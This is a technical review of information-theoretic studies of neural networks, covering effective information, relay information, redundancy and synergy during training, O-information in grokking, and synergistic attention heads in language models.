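Two early studies compared groups of neurons with their parts in tiny trained classifiers. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) fed random noise into one layer at a time and measured how much of it reached the next layer. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami traced information about handwritten digits through a hidden layer of 20 neurons.

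### Effective information

The mutual information between two layers normally depends on the data as well as the weights. Marrow and colleagues wanted a measure that depends on the weights alone, so they replaced the data with noise. They set every neuron in a layer L₁ to a random value, spread evenly over its range and independent of the other neurons, and recorded the activations in the next layer, L₂. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the two layers under these conditions:

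EI = I(L₁;L₂), with L₁ set to uniform random noise

With real images, two neurons may share information only because both respond to the same feature. Random noise rules this out, so any information about L₁ that appears in L₂ must have come through the connections. EI can't exceed the channel capacity of the layer, since uniform noise is only one possible input distribution. EI also doesn't depend on labels, so a layer that transmits irrelevant detail can have a higher EI than one that keeps only the label.

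For a single connection between two neurons without biases, EI depends on the weight and the activation function. A weight near zero barely changes the receiving neuron's activation. A very large weight pushes a sigmoid neuron, whose S-shaped response runs from 0 to 1, close to 1 for almost every input, so its activation again carries little information about the input. EI is highest at an intermediate weight, so the largest weights in a network do not always transmit the most information. Marrow and colleagues put this intermediate weight at e (about 2.72) for sigmoid neurons, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh and 1 for ReLU.

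These peaks stayed in the same place whether the researchers sorted activations into 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins. The EI values, in bits, rose with the number of bins, so they are comparable only if the binning is the same.

### The joint term

To compare a layer with its parts, Marrow and colleagues also measured the mutual information between each neuron i in L₁ and each neuron j in L₂, with all of L₁ still random, and added up the results:

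EI_parts = Σ I(i;j)

The joint term is the difference between the whole and this sum:

φ = EI − EI_parts

Three cases with fair coins as inputs show how it behaves.

- **One output computes the XOR of two inputs.** The inputs together determine the output, so EI is 1 bit. Neither input alone gives any information about it, so the sum is 0 and the joint term is +1.
- **Two outputs both copy one input.** The outputs together reveal one coin flip, so EI is 1 bit. Each connection carries that bit, so the sum is 2 and the joint term is −1.
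- **Two outputs each copy a different input.** EI is 2 bits, the sum is 2 bits and the joint term is 0.

A positive joint term means combinations of signals carry information that is absent from the separate connections, and a negative one means the connections carry overlapping information. These effects can cancel, so a layer that contains both the XOR and the copied input has a joint term of 0, just like a layer of separate copies.

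The parts here are connections, not neurons, so the joint term doesn't quite test the single-neuron view. It can also be positive for operations much simpler than XOR. No single sigmoid, tanh or ReLU neuron can compute XOR from its inputs, but every neuron does addition, which is enough to make the joint term positive. For example, if a neuron counts the heads in two fair coin flips, the count has an entropy of 1.5 bits and each coin gives 0.5 bits about it, so the joint term is +0.5 bits.

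### Sensitivity and degeneracy

Marrow and colleagues also split EI in another way. Sensitivity is again a sum over connections, but with only one input neuron random at a time. Degeneracy is what remains after subtracting EI:

degeneracy = sensitivity − EI

The researchers describe degeneracy as the information that a layer loses because connections overlap. The formula for sensitivity looks almost identical to the one for EI_parts, but the appendix to the published paper and the documentation of the researchers' software, deep-ei, show that all the other inputs are random as well for EI_parts, while they are fixed at 0 for sensitivity. If the two were the same, degeneracy would be the joint term with its sign reversed and not a separate measurement.

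The table adds OR and AND to the three earlier cases. All figures are in bits.

| Layer | EI | Sum over connections | Joint term | Sensitivity | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs | 1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| One input copied to two outputs | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| Two inputs, each copied once | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| OR of two inputs | 0.81 | 0.62 | +0.19 | 2 | +1.19 |
| AND of two inputs | 0.81 | 0.62 | +0.19 | 0 | −0.81 |

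For XOR, fixing one input at 0 makes the output a copy of the other, so each connection scores one bit, and the joint term and the degeneracy are both +1. For the copied input, degeneracy is also +1, but the joint term is −1. Degeneracy therefore doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy, and a rise in it during training doesn't mean that joint effects are shrinking.

Another problem is that sensitivity depends on what 0 means. OR and AND are the same function with "on" and "off" exchanged, and EI and the joint term are the same for both, but their degeneracies differ by 2 bits. With the other input fixed at 0, an OR neuron copies its remaining input, while an AND neuron never turns on. For a sigmoid neuron, 0 is the bottom of the range, and for a tanh neuron it is the middle. The joint term is therefore the safer of the two measures for comparing a whole with its parts.

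### Effective information during training

Marrow and colleagues trained networks on two tasks. The first was the Iris task, which is to identify a flower as one of three species from four measurements. These networks had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The second was to classify handwritten digits from 0 to 4, using images shrunk from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5. These networks had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. Computing EI accurately for larger networks would have taken too much computation. All the neurons were sigmoid and had no biases.

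The researchers trained three networks for each task, starting from different random weights, for 4,000 epochs on Iris and 500 on digits. They measured EI with 10 million noise samples. They don't give the number of bins for these measurements, but they used 8 when testing how many samples EI needs.

EI changed most while the error was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. Networks with tanh or ReLU neurons behaved similarly. The match in timing was judged from the curves rather than tested statistically, but it fits the idea that the gain from training involves real changes in what the connections transmit.

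In many runs, especially in the hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy rose later. Marrow and colleagues suggest that layers adapt to the task in stages. A classifier has to become degenerate in some sense, because it must give the same answer to many different images.

However, the early rise has a simpler explanation. All the starting weights were between −0.5 and 0.5, far below the most informative weight of 2.72. With 8 bins, the output of a sigmoid neuron that receives one input through a weight of 0.5 always falls in the same bin, so every connection would start with a sensitivity of exactly 0 bits. More bins would give a small positive value. Sensitivity then has to rise as the weights grow, whatever the network is learning. The study did not include a network trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much of the rise depends on the task.

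How much a layer's sensitivity and degeneracy change during training also depends partly on the number of hidden layers in the network. Digit networks with one and five hidden layers were as accurate as the original, which had two. Both measures changed a great deal in the network with one hidden layer but hardly changed in any layer of the network with five.

### Why the digit networks had a larger joint term

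The joint term rose higher in the digit networks than in the Iris networks. Marrow and colleagues think this is because recognising digits requires learning more joint effects, whereas the Iris classes are mostly separable by straight lines. The comparison matters for the circuit view because it is their main evidence that training produces information in combinations of signals, but two differences between the networks weaken it.

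The number of inputs affects the joint term. A neuron that counts heads has a joint term of 1.15 bits with 4 coins and 2.63 bits with 25, although it only adds in both cases. As the number of coins grows, each one gives less information about the total, so the sum over connections stays small while the entropy of the total rises. The first layer of an Iris network has 4 inputs and that of a digit network has 25, so one would expect a larger joint term for digits even if both networks combined their inputs in the same simple way. But the number of inputs already differed before training, so it doesn't by itself explain an increase over training.

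The other is sampling. With 8 bins, 4 inputs have 4,096 possible patterns, and 10 million samples cover each of them more than 2,000 times. The 25 inputs have about 4 × 10²² patterns, so practically every sample is unique and counting overestimates EI. The sum over connections avoids this problem because it needs only 64 combinations of bins for each pair of neurons. Subtracting this accurate sum from the overestimated whole makes the joint term too large. The bias can also grow during training, because larger weights spread the outputs over more bins. The convergence test covered EI only for layers up to six neurons wide, where the estimates levelled off by 10 million samples.

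The same imbalance makes the method hard to scale up. For large layers, Marrow and colleagues could estimate EI_parts from up to 2 million samples by fitting a curve and extrapolating it to 10¹⁵ samples. They had no similar method for EI itself, which is needed to calculate the joint term.

*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) describes a way to calculate EI from a formula instead of by counting. It treats a network's output as a normal distribution centred on its prediction, with a spread set by the size of its errors. The method also divides EI by the number of input dimensions, since larger models almost always score higher otherwise. This division would make the comparison between Iris and digits fairer, but the result would depend on the assumption of normally distributed errors, which replaces the bins.

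### Relay information

Hintze and Adami studied actual digits rather than noise. They wanted to know which hidden neurons pass on the information that links the digit in the image to the network's answer. They divided the hidden layer into a chosen set, with activations T_R, and all the remaining neurons, with activations T₀. With Y for the label and Ŷ for the answer, relay information is

I_R = I(Y;Ŷ;T_R | T₀)

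The three-way term is the information that the label, the answer and the chosen set all share, and the condition removes whatever the remaining neurons already account for. One can write it as a difference:

I_R = I(Y;Ŷ|T₀) − I(Y;Ŷ|T₀,T_R)

The whole hidden layer determines the answer, so once both T₀ and T_R are known, the label adds no information about the answer and the last term is zero. This is only approximately true if one rounds the activations, as Hintze and Adami did. Relay information is then the information that the label and the answer still share when one knows every neuron outside the set.

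Suppose a network with two hidden neurons always passes on a one-bit message correctly. The table shows two measures, in bits, of the information in neuron 1.

| How the neurons hold the message | Single-unit information | Relay information |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 holds it, neuron 2 holds nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Both hold a copy | 1 | 0 |
| The message is masked, so only the pair reveals it | 0 | 1 |

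Single-unit information includes redundant and unique information, while relay information includes unique and synergistic information. A neuron in a masked code therefore looks useless when measured by single-unit information but indispensable when measured by relay information. The opposite is true of a neuron with a duplicate.

### Removing neurons one at a time

A layer of 20 neurons has 1,048,575 possible sets with at least one member. To avoid testing them all, Hintze and Adami used a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back:

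1. Start with all 20 neurons in the relay set.
2. Try removing each neuron in turn and measure the information that the others still relay.
3. Permanently remove the neuron whose loss costs least.
4. Repeat with the 19 that are left, then 18, and so on.

This takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 tests. On a desktop computer, it took about 30 seconds for all ten digits, compared with about 24 hours to test every possible set.

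The search relies on the fact that removing a group of neurons has at least as large an effect as removing any one of its members. Removing a pair therefore can't have a smaller effect than removing the single neuron that matters least, so removing one neuron at a time doesn't miss a better option at that step.

Redundancy can still mislead the search. If two neurons are copies, removing either one has no effect, so both look unimportant, but once one is gone, the other may be essential. Hintze and Adami give a harder example with ten neurons, in which a group of three relays a message together and a separate pair relays the same message. All five look equally dispensable. If the search happens to remove one of the pair, it is left with the group of three, although the pair would have been enough.

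A search that followed every branch after a tie would find both groups but take much longer. Hintze and Adami did not try this because they did not expect redundant groups to be common. Their results for the ordinary network make that expectation doubtful.

The formula for relay information also doesn't match the search, which affects how one interprets the scores. In the explanation of the search, removing one of two copies loses no information, because the other copy still holds the message. By the formula, the remaining neuron would score 0, because the removed copy now belongs to T₀ and already accounts for the message. The printed algorithm conditions on neurons removed at earlier steps but not on the neuron being tried for removal, so it agrees with the explanation for the first removal.

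### Smeared and localised information

The ordinary network had 784 inputs, 20 hidden tanh neurons and 10 outputs, and learned all ten digits at once. Hintze and Adami also built a control network in which they knew where the information had to be. They trained ten separate networks, one per digit, each with two hidden neurons and one output. They then joined these into one network with 20 hidden neurons, set all connections between the parts to zero and did no further training.

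The ordinary network reached 96% accuracy after 43 epochs. The small networks took much longer but each reached 98% on its own digit.

The researchers gave each neuron two scores for each digit. Its essentiality is the information lost when only that neuron is removed from the full set. Its importance is the total loss over the whole search, up to and including its own removal. They added up the losses to account for groups like the masked pair, where removing the first neuron destroys the message, so removing the second loses no more information, although both were necessary. But because the total never falls, the neurons the search removes last get the highest importance, even if each contributes little.

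In the control network, both scores identified the right pair of neurons for each digit, apart from some sampling noise. One neuron appeared to relay information about the digit 1 but was entirely non-essential.

In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many neurons, and most neurons helped recognise several digits. Hintze and Adami call this smearing. They also found that many neurons with high importance scores had low essentiality, which they interpret as a sign of redundancy.

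The mismatch between the formula and the search changes what a low essentiality means. If essentiality is the loss when the removed neuron is ignored, a low value means that the other neurons can replace it, as Hintze and Adami assume. Applied strictly, the formula makes the first loss equal to the information that the neuron by itself shares with the label and the answer, and a low value would instead point to a neuron that matters only in combination with others.

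Another of their measurements supports redundancy. After reducing every activation to one of two values, they found the hidden layer had an entropy of only 3.319 bits, about the entropy of ten equally common patterns. If the layer has ten such patterns, one for each digit, then any neuron that varies at all carries at least 0.47 bits about the digit. Twenty of them would carry at least 9.4 bits in total, almost three times what the layer holds, so redundancy would have to exceed synergy by at least 6 bits.

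The researchers also cite that entropy to argue that they had enough images, since a layer that uses only about ten of its possible patterns needs much less data. This reasoning may not hold for their suggestion that the search could handle 1,000 neurons in 24 hours. The number of tests would be manageable, but a wider layer may use many more patterns and so need more data.

The control network shows that the digits task does not require smearing, since two neurons per digit are enough if each pair learns separately. When all 20 neurons learned together, the information spread out. A network that is right 96% of the time transmits about 2.95 bits about the digit if its errors are evenly spread, and an untrained one transmits close to 0, so nearly all of the gain from training passed through a distributed and overlapping group of neurons. This is evidence against the idea that a few individual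 neurons account for the gain. It is weaker evidence for synergy, because redundancy also spreads information across a group. Hintze and Adami did not measure the relays before training, so the study does not show how each neuron's share changed.

### How well the search predicts damage

Hintze and Adami checked the search against all possible sets of the 20 neurons. Fewer than 0.9% of sets matched or beat the ones the search had found. That is a good result for 210 tests, though 0.9% of a million sets is about 9,000. They attribute the misses to noise in the estimates and to redundant groups.

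They also tested by ablation whether the network uses the information. They set the activations of a group of neurons to 0 and measured how much this damaged recognition of each digit. Larger groups tend to relay more information, and losing them tends to do more damage, so the analysis included group size. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the control network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. It was a much better predictor than group size.

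One would expect the weaker result for the ordinary network if many neurons can stand in for one another. Hintze and Adami also point out that ablation has its own ambiguities. Fixing a neuron at 1 has no effect if it was always at 1, and replacing its activation with random numbers sends noise to the next layer. They chose 0 as the closest equivalent to deleting the neuron.

### Later work on more and larger networks

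In a follow-up, *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023) used relay information on many more networks of the same size. They trained 100 digit classifiers with 20 hidden neurons at each of several dropout rates. Over a wide range of rates, dropout made the information more smeared. This fits the way dropout works, since a network that keeps losing random neurons in training can't reliably recognize a digit using only a few of them.

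Sardar and colleagues also altered the test images slightly in the direction most likely to cause mistakes, and the less smeared networks were more robust to this kind of change. This correlation across trained networks doesn't prove that smearing causes the weakness. The results do show that networks with the same accuracy can differ in how they divide information among their neurons, and that a training setting can change that division.

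Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, searched for the most informative groups of neurons without using labels. They reduced each activation to its sign and looked for the set of neurons that best preserves how often each pattern occurs in the full layer. For a layer of 10 neurons, they tried every set of a given size. For a layer of 25, they used simulated annealing, a random search that occasionally accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck.

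On digits and on an artificial task, the chosen groups classified better than random groups of the same size, most clearly when the groups were small. The choice of neurons therefore matters, as well as their number. However, the score differs from joint information in that it shows no loss when removing neurons merges two equally common patterns, even though the remaining neurons can no longer distinguish them.

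*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a large-scale version of these tests. It covers three image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, trained on small photographs from 100 classes. The unit is a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image. The researchers estimated how much each channel reveals about the network's margin (the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other). They also estimated how much each channel's activity overlaps with that of other channels in the same layer.

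They then removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining. Where the removal did noticeable harm, they tried to reconstruct the missing channel from the eight best substitutes in its layer. This helped in 84% of cases and typically undid about 69% of the damage. Among channels with similar task information, performance recovered more when other channels could reconstruct the missing one well. Within these groups, task information did not predict recovery. The effects were modest, with a correlation of about 0.22 between how well a channel could be reconstructed and how much performance recovered.

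The same pattern appeared when the researchers removed many channels at once. Pruning by scores based on a channel's input and its overlap with other channels left accuracy 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points higher than pruning by scores based on task information, averaged over different amounts of pruning. Removing the channels with the smallest weights worked better still in VGG-16, but not in the other two networks.

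A channel can thus carry a lot of task information by itself without the network depending on it, as in the 20-neuron classifiers. Safaai and colleagues also found that a channel in an early layer often has a near-duplicate, whereas replacing one in a deeper layer takes a larger group of channels. These distributed groups grow during training, so training adds some redundancy that can be detected only by looking at groups of channels.

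All these estimates come from correlations rather than counts of joint patterns, so the method works on layers with hundreds of channels but can miss a code like the masked message. The small networks allow a more direct comparison of the whole with its parts, and the large ones show that overlap between units still matters at a more realistic size.

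## What training does to redundancy and synergy

Training could add information to single neurons, copy the same information into many neurons, or spread information over combinations of neurons. Safaai and colleagues found that overlapping groups of channels grow while image classifiers train, which suggests copying. But their estimates rely on correlations. Results are more mixed in studies that separate redundant, unique and synergistic information, where the balance among the three changes during training.

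### Copies first, then specialised neurons

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, tracked all three kinds of information through training. They trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on handwritten digits. These generative models learn how images and labels occur together. Each had one visible layer and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and each hidden neuron turned on or off at random, with a probability that depended on its input. They used shuffled data to correct the information estimates for bias.

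At first, the hidden neurons carried almost no information about the digit. Single-unit information then rose in all of them. From midway through training, about half the neurons kept gaining information while the rest fell back to low values, even though the network as a whole kept improving. Tax and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that training may have got stuck in a poor solution, or that some neurons came to contribute through synergy and so carried less information alone.

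The researchers also split the information that pairs of neurons carried about the digit into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Early in training, most of it was redundant. Later, as the neurons specialised, unique information became the largest part. Synergy rose throughout training but was never the largest part. Other formulas for redundancy, including BROJA, gave the same pattern.

The early gains in single neurons overstate the group's gain because the neurons were learning much the same thing. Later gains came from neurons becoming different from one another. This result fits the single-neuron view better than most of the evidence from small classifiers, although half the neurons ended up with little information of their own. One reason for caution is that the hidden neurons in this design also connect to units that hold the label, so they can get information about the label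 directly rather than from the image. Both phases also happened very early in training, and the networks were still wrong about 20% of the time at the end.

### Dropout and ablation in networks that copy or combine

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, compared small networks trained on tasks with known requirements. Each network had two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons. In the COPY task, the network outputs the first of two input bits and ignores the second. In the XOR task, it has to combine the two bits.

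For each pair of neurons in a layer, the researchers measured the information about the activations of the whole next layer, Y. Their main formulas, known as minimum mutual information (MMI), were:

R = min[I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)]

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max[I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)]

Redundancy is thus the information that the less informative neuron carries, and synergy is the information that the pair adds to the more informative one. The researchers averaged both quantities over pairs and divided them by the pair's joint information. Because the results are shares, synergy's share can rise while synergy in bits falls.

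The networks were trained with dropout rates of 0, 10, 30 and 50%. More dropout increased the share of redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks, and the effect also appeared in networks with 20 neurons per layer. This fits Sardar and colleagues' finding that dropout spreads information over more neurons. The main text gives significance levels but no effect sizes, so it's hard to say how large the change was.

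Proca and colleagues then ranked the neurons in each layer by their average synergy with the others and switched them off one by one. Removing the most synergistic neurons first hurt performance more than removing the least synergistic first, especially for XOR. Networks trained on COPY with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone. XOR networks trained with dropout were still sensitive to losing synergistic neurons.

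This shows that the ranking picks out important neurons, but synergy may not be what makes them important. A ReLU neuron that never turns on has zero synergy with every other neuron, and switching it off changes nothing. Networks that use ten neurons for only four possible inputs are likely to have several such neurons, and switching neurons off from the bottom of the ranking would remove these among the first. Ranking neurons by single-unit information would also put them last. Amjad and colleagues found that this simpler ranking generally works within a layer, so comparing the two would show whether synergy adds anything.

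### More inputs to combine

In another experiment, the networks controlled agents in a simulated 3D world. Each agent stood on a platform between barriers made of wall (0) or cardboard (1). It had to work out from the barriers whether a hidden reward was in front of it or behind. In the 2-bit version, the answer was the XOR of two barriers. In the 3-bit version, it depended on whether the number of cardboard barriers was odd or even.

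One set of agents learned the 2-bit task and then trained on the 3-bit task. The share of synergy rose significantly from the first task to the second, even though the agents never fully mastered the 3-bit task. Another set learned the 2-bit task on platforms 10, 20 and then 30 units long, which delayed the reward without giving the agents more to combine. These agents learned the task at all three lengths, but the share of synergy did not change significantly.

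The longer platforms are a useful control because they suggest that extra training alone doesn't explain the rise. But the statistical tests compared each set of agents with itself at an earlier stage. They did not test whether synergy rose more in one set than in the other, and a nonsignificant change isn't necessarily zero.

Proca and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back to themselves over time, on pairs of decision tasks. In each task, the network had to report which of two signals was stronger. The signals came through one of two sets of inputs, called modalities. Some pairs of tasks used the same modality and others used different ones. The networks learned either one task after the other or both at once, with their examples mixed.

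When the tasks used the same modality, mixed and sequential training gave similar accuracy and synergy. When they used different modalities, mixed training gave higher accuracy and a larger share of synergy. Networks that learned the tasks in sequence partly forgot the first one. Among networks with mixed training, those that learned tasks from different modalities had more synergy than those that learned similar tasks. The training schedule therefore seems to have mattered mainly because it determined whether the network could still do both tasks at the end.

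### When separate information counts as synergy

These results depend heavily on the formula. Suppose one neuron carries a bit from the first modality, another carries an independent bit from the second, and the next layer receives both. This is the same case as the four-class example. MMI, like Williams and Beer's formula, gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, while BROJA gives 1 bit of unique information for each neuron.

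If both neurons instead carried the same bit, MMI would give 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. Moving from one modality to two could therefore raise the share of synergy from 0 to 50% simply because different neurons specialise in different inputs. A third barrier in the 3D world could have the same effect.

Proca and colleagues repeated many of their measurements with Williams and Beer's formula and got consistent results. This agreement is limited evidence, because both formulas have the same weakness. Riedl and Rosas recommend adding a second measure that can disagree with the first, and testing both on a case with two separate bits, where MMI and BROJA give different results.

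XOR requires a network to combine its inputs, whatever formula one uses. The experiments with more inputs and modalities show only that neurons in these networks overlap less when the task depends on more varied information. It remains open whether that information is in single neurons or only in combinations of them.

### O-information

Other researchers have studied grokking, the late jump from memorising examples to generalising. Their main tool is O-information, which *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) introduced as a measure of the balance between redundancy and synergy in a group. For n variables, with X₋ⱼ standing for all of them except Xⱼ, it is:

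Ω = (n − 2)H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)]

A positive value means redundancy dominates, and a negative value means synergy dominates. The table shows the calculation, in bits, for three copies of a fair bit and for an XOR triple (two independent fair bits and their XOR).

| Quantity | Three copies | XOR triple |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of all three | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy of each variable | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of each pair | 1 | 2 |
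| O-information | 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1 | 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 |

The O-information of a group depends partly on its size. It is +8 bits for ten copies of a random bit, and −8 bits for nine independent random bits and a tenth that is their XOR. For two variables, it is always 0.

An O-information near 0 may also result from strong redundancy and synergy that cancel out, as *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) notes. For example, a group that contains three copies of one bit and a separate XOR triple has an O-information of 0.

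O-information measures how neurons depend on one another and, unlike the decompositions used so far, has no target. Three neurons that copy the same irrelevant noise score +1, just like three neurons that copy the label. A change in O-information during training therefore doesn't show whether the neurons carry more information about the label.

### Grokking in modular addition

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. For example, 60 + 50 gives 13. The networks trained on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs. Over all pairs, either number alone gives 0 bits of information about the answer, while both together give all 6.60 bits, so the task is purely synergistic.

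Each network had one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons. The researchers sorted these into ten clusters of similar neurons and calculated the O-information for every combination of two or more clusters. They took the lowest value as a measure of synergy and the highest as a measure of redundancy. The two values can come from different combinations, so synergy and redundancy can both increase at the same time.

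With a weak penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, training went through five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High |
| Emergence | Rises quickly | Falls |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls |
| Delayed emergence | Rises quickly | Rises quickly |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises |

The error on new examples peaked during emergence. Accuracy on new examples rose during decoupling, as synergy fell. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the network first combines many features and then drops the combinations it doesn't need. With stronger weight decay, synergy reached a higher peak and decoupling followed without the two phases in between.

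The researchers tested whether the synergistic neurons matter by training them alone, with all other neurons set to zero. These neurons did about as well as the full network under weak weight decay and generalised in fewer epochs under stronger weight decay. However, in networks that went straight from emergence to decoupling, the neurons outside the synergistic group did not do much worse when trained alone, so this is weak evidence that synergy causes generalisation. Synergy also peaked early in networks that later generalised, and the peak was lower in networks with too much weight decay to generalise, but the researchers did not test this pattern statistically.

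The method may also miss or distort much of the redundancy and synergy in the network. Merging similar neurons into clusters hides the redundancy within each cluster. There are 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters, so the most extreme values are partly due to chance.

A further problem is estimation. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) says that calculating O-information from data requires either estimating the variables' probability distribution or assuming a form for it, typically a normal distribution. Clauw and colleagues did the latter with a Gaussian copula, which reshapes each variable into a normal distribution and then calculates entropy from the correlations between pairs. As in the masked message, every such correlation in an XOR triple is 0, so the estimate would be about 0 instead of −1. The method can detect synergy in sums. For example, if a third signal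 is the sum of two independent normal signals and noise of the same variance, the O-information of the three signals is −0.21 bits. The synergy found in this study is therefore a kind that addition can produce, and the networks may also contain XOR-like synergy that the method could not detect.

### Grokking in a tensor network

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, studied two tensor networks, which have no neurons in the usual sense. A tensor network represents one very large table of weights as a chain of small tables, a method that comes from quantum physics. One model classified tiny images as dresses, sneakers or bags, and the other used satellite measurements to distinguish vineyards, olive groves and cropland.

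The researchers calculated the O-information of each model's three output scores, one per class. It was strongly negative in both models at first. In the clothing model, it jumped to positive values after eight or nine passes along the chain, around the time accuracy improved. In the satellite model, it rose later but stayed negative, and that model did poorly on new examples. Pomarico and colleagues conclude that redundancy between outputs is a sign of successful learning.

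A calculation casts doubt on this. Suppose a perfect classifier sees three equally common classes and gives a score of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. Each score has an entropy of 0.918 bits, and any two of them determine the third, so each pair has the full entropy of 1.585 bits. The O-information is 1.585 + 3(0.918 − 1.585) = −0.42 bits, so perfect classification makes the outputs slightly synergistic by this measure.

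Positive values could reflect a partial failure. The clothing model recognised about 90% of sneakers in new images but fewer than 10% of bags. If the three scores depended mainly on whether an image looked more like a sneaker or a dress, they would behave like three copies of one bit, with an O-information near +1. The real scores vary continuously, so this is only one possible explanation.

The clothing model also isn't a typical case of grokking. Its accuracy on the training images rose steadily and levelled off near 70%, so there was no long period in which it had memorised them.

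### Why the directions disagree

Riedl and Rosas expect the shift from redundancy to synergy in grokking to happen when the network generalises. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the error. When an input is informative only in combination with others, changing one weight may have almost no effect, so training gets little guidance. They therefore expect training to pick up redundant and unique information first, and synergy only once it finds several weights that work together.

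The modular addition study has been cited as partial support for the prediction that networks shift from redundancy to synergy when they start to generalise. Its networks did make that shift, but earlier, in the emergence phase. When their accuracy on new examples rose, they moved back towards redundancy. The clothing model also moved from synergy to redundancy as it improved. The evidence so far therefore supports a rise in synergy at some point before generalisation, but not the predicted shift when accuracy on new examples jumps.

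Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of variables. The prediction is about information that parts of a system carry about a target, while the modular addition study looked at how clusters of hidden neurons depend on one another, and the tensor-network study did the same for output scores. Synergy and redundancy could both increase at different places in a network if it combines its inputs in the hidden layer (synergy) and then sends the result to several neurons (redundancy).

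The task doesn't determine the direction either. In modular addition, neither number alone identifies the answer, even for the examples in the training set. A network that memorises those examples also has to combine the two numbers, so it needs synergy between the inputs both before and after the jump. Any shift at the jump must be in how the hidden neurons represent the combination.

The two studies also use different estimators. Pomarico and colleagues used one based on distances between neighbouring data points, which can in principle detect XOR-like synergy that a Gaussian copula misses. If hidden neurons moved from additive to XOR-like combinations during decoupling, the copula estimate could fall even if synergy did not. Applying both estimators to the same modular addition networks, with the correct answer as the target, would test the prediction much better than comparing these two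 studies.

### Task, training method and network size

The COPY and XOR networks had the same design and dropout rates, so comparing them most clearly separates the effects of the task from those of the training method. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks, so this increase comes from the training method. Dropout also reduced redundancy and synergy between the two input bits in the COPY networks but not in the XOR networks, so its effect at the input depended on the task.

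Under the MMI formulas, a first layer that keeps both input bits has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, while a layer that keeps only one input bit has 0 for both. The fall in the COPY networks therefore suggests that they stopped passing on the bit they didn't need. XOR networks need both bits at any dropout rate.

Weight decay, another part of the training method, changed the height and timing of the peak in synergy on the same modular addition task. Starting from larger weights, without any weight decay, also led directly to an emergence phase. Since the size of the weights affects when the peak occurs, the order of the phases isn't a fixed property of the task.

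Other changes come from network size. Tax and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines with between 20 and 500 hidden neurons on the same digits. As the networks grew, the error fell from about 20% to about 5%, but single neurons also carried less information. Neurons in larger networks were less correlated, so a larger share of each pair's information was unique, but the number of unique bits per pair still fell.

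The effect of network size on synergy depended on how many neurons the researchers examined together. For larger groups, the share of synergy peaked in larger networks. Riedl and Rosas say that greater width reduces synergy and greater depth increases it. For pairs of neurons, the results are compatible with their claim about width, but researchers who examine only pairs can mistake synergy that has spread over larger groups for synergy that has disappeared.

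Early redundancy may be a more general feature of learning. It appeared in restricted Boltzmann machines of several sizes and in the modular addition networks, despite their different tasks and training methods. The shared cause may be that many neurons initially respond to the same easily learned patterns. Later changes differed more, with the digit networks moving mainly towards unique information and the modular addition networks going through at least one rise and fall in synergy.

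## Synergy between attention heads in language models

Most of the evidence on synergy so far comes from networks with tens or hundreds of neurons. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas et al., 2026) looked for it in language models with a billion or more parameters. It reports that attention heads in the middle layers interact mainly through synergy, that this pattern develops during training, and that performance depends heavily on these heads. The method comes from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi et al., 2022), which linked redundancy in the brain to sensing and movement, and synergy to complex thought.

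### Scoring each head

The method reduces each head to a single number that changes from word to word, then measures how well pairs of these numbers predict their own future. It has six steps:

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social understanding.
2. Let the model write 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in response to each prompt. At every token, record the size of each head's output. The output is a list of numbers, and its size, called the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, the output (3, 4) has a size of 5.
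3. For every pair of heads, estimate the mutual information between their two sizes at one token and their two sizes at the next.
4. Split this total into parts and keep two of them, persistent synergy and persistent redundancy.
5. Average both over all tokens and prompts, and then, for each head, over all the pairs it belongs to.
6. Rank the heads from least to most synergistic and from least to most redundant, and subtract the second rank from the first.

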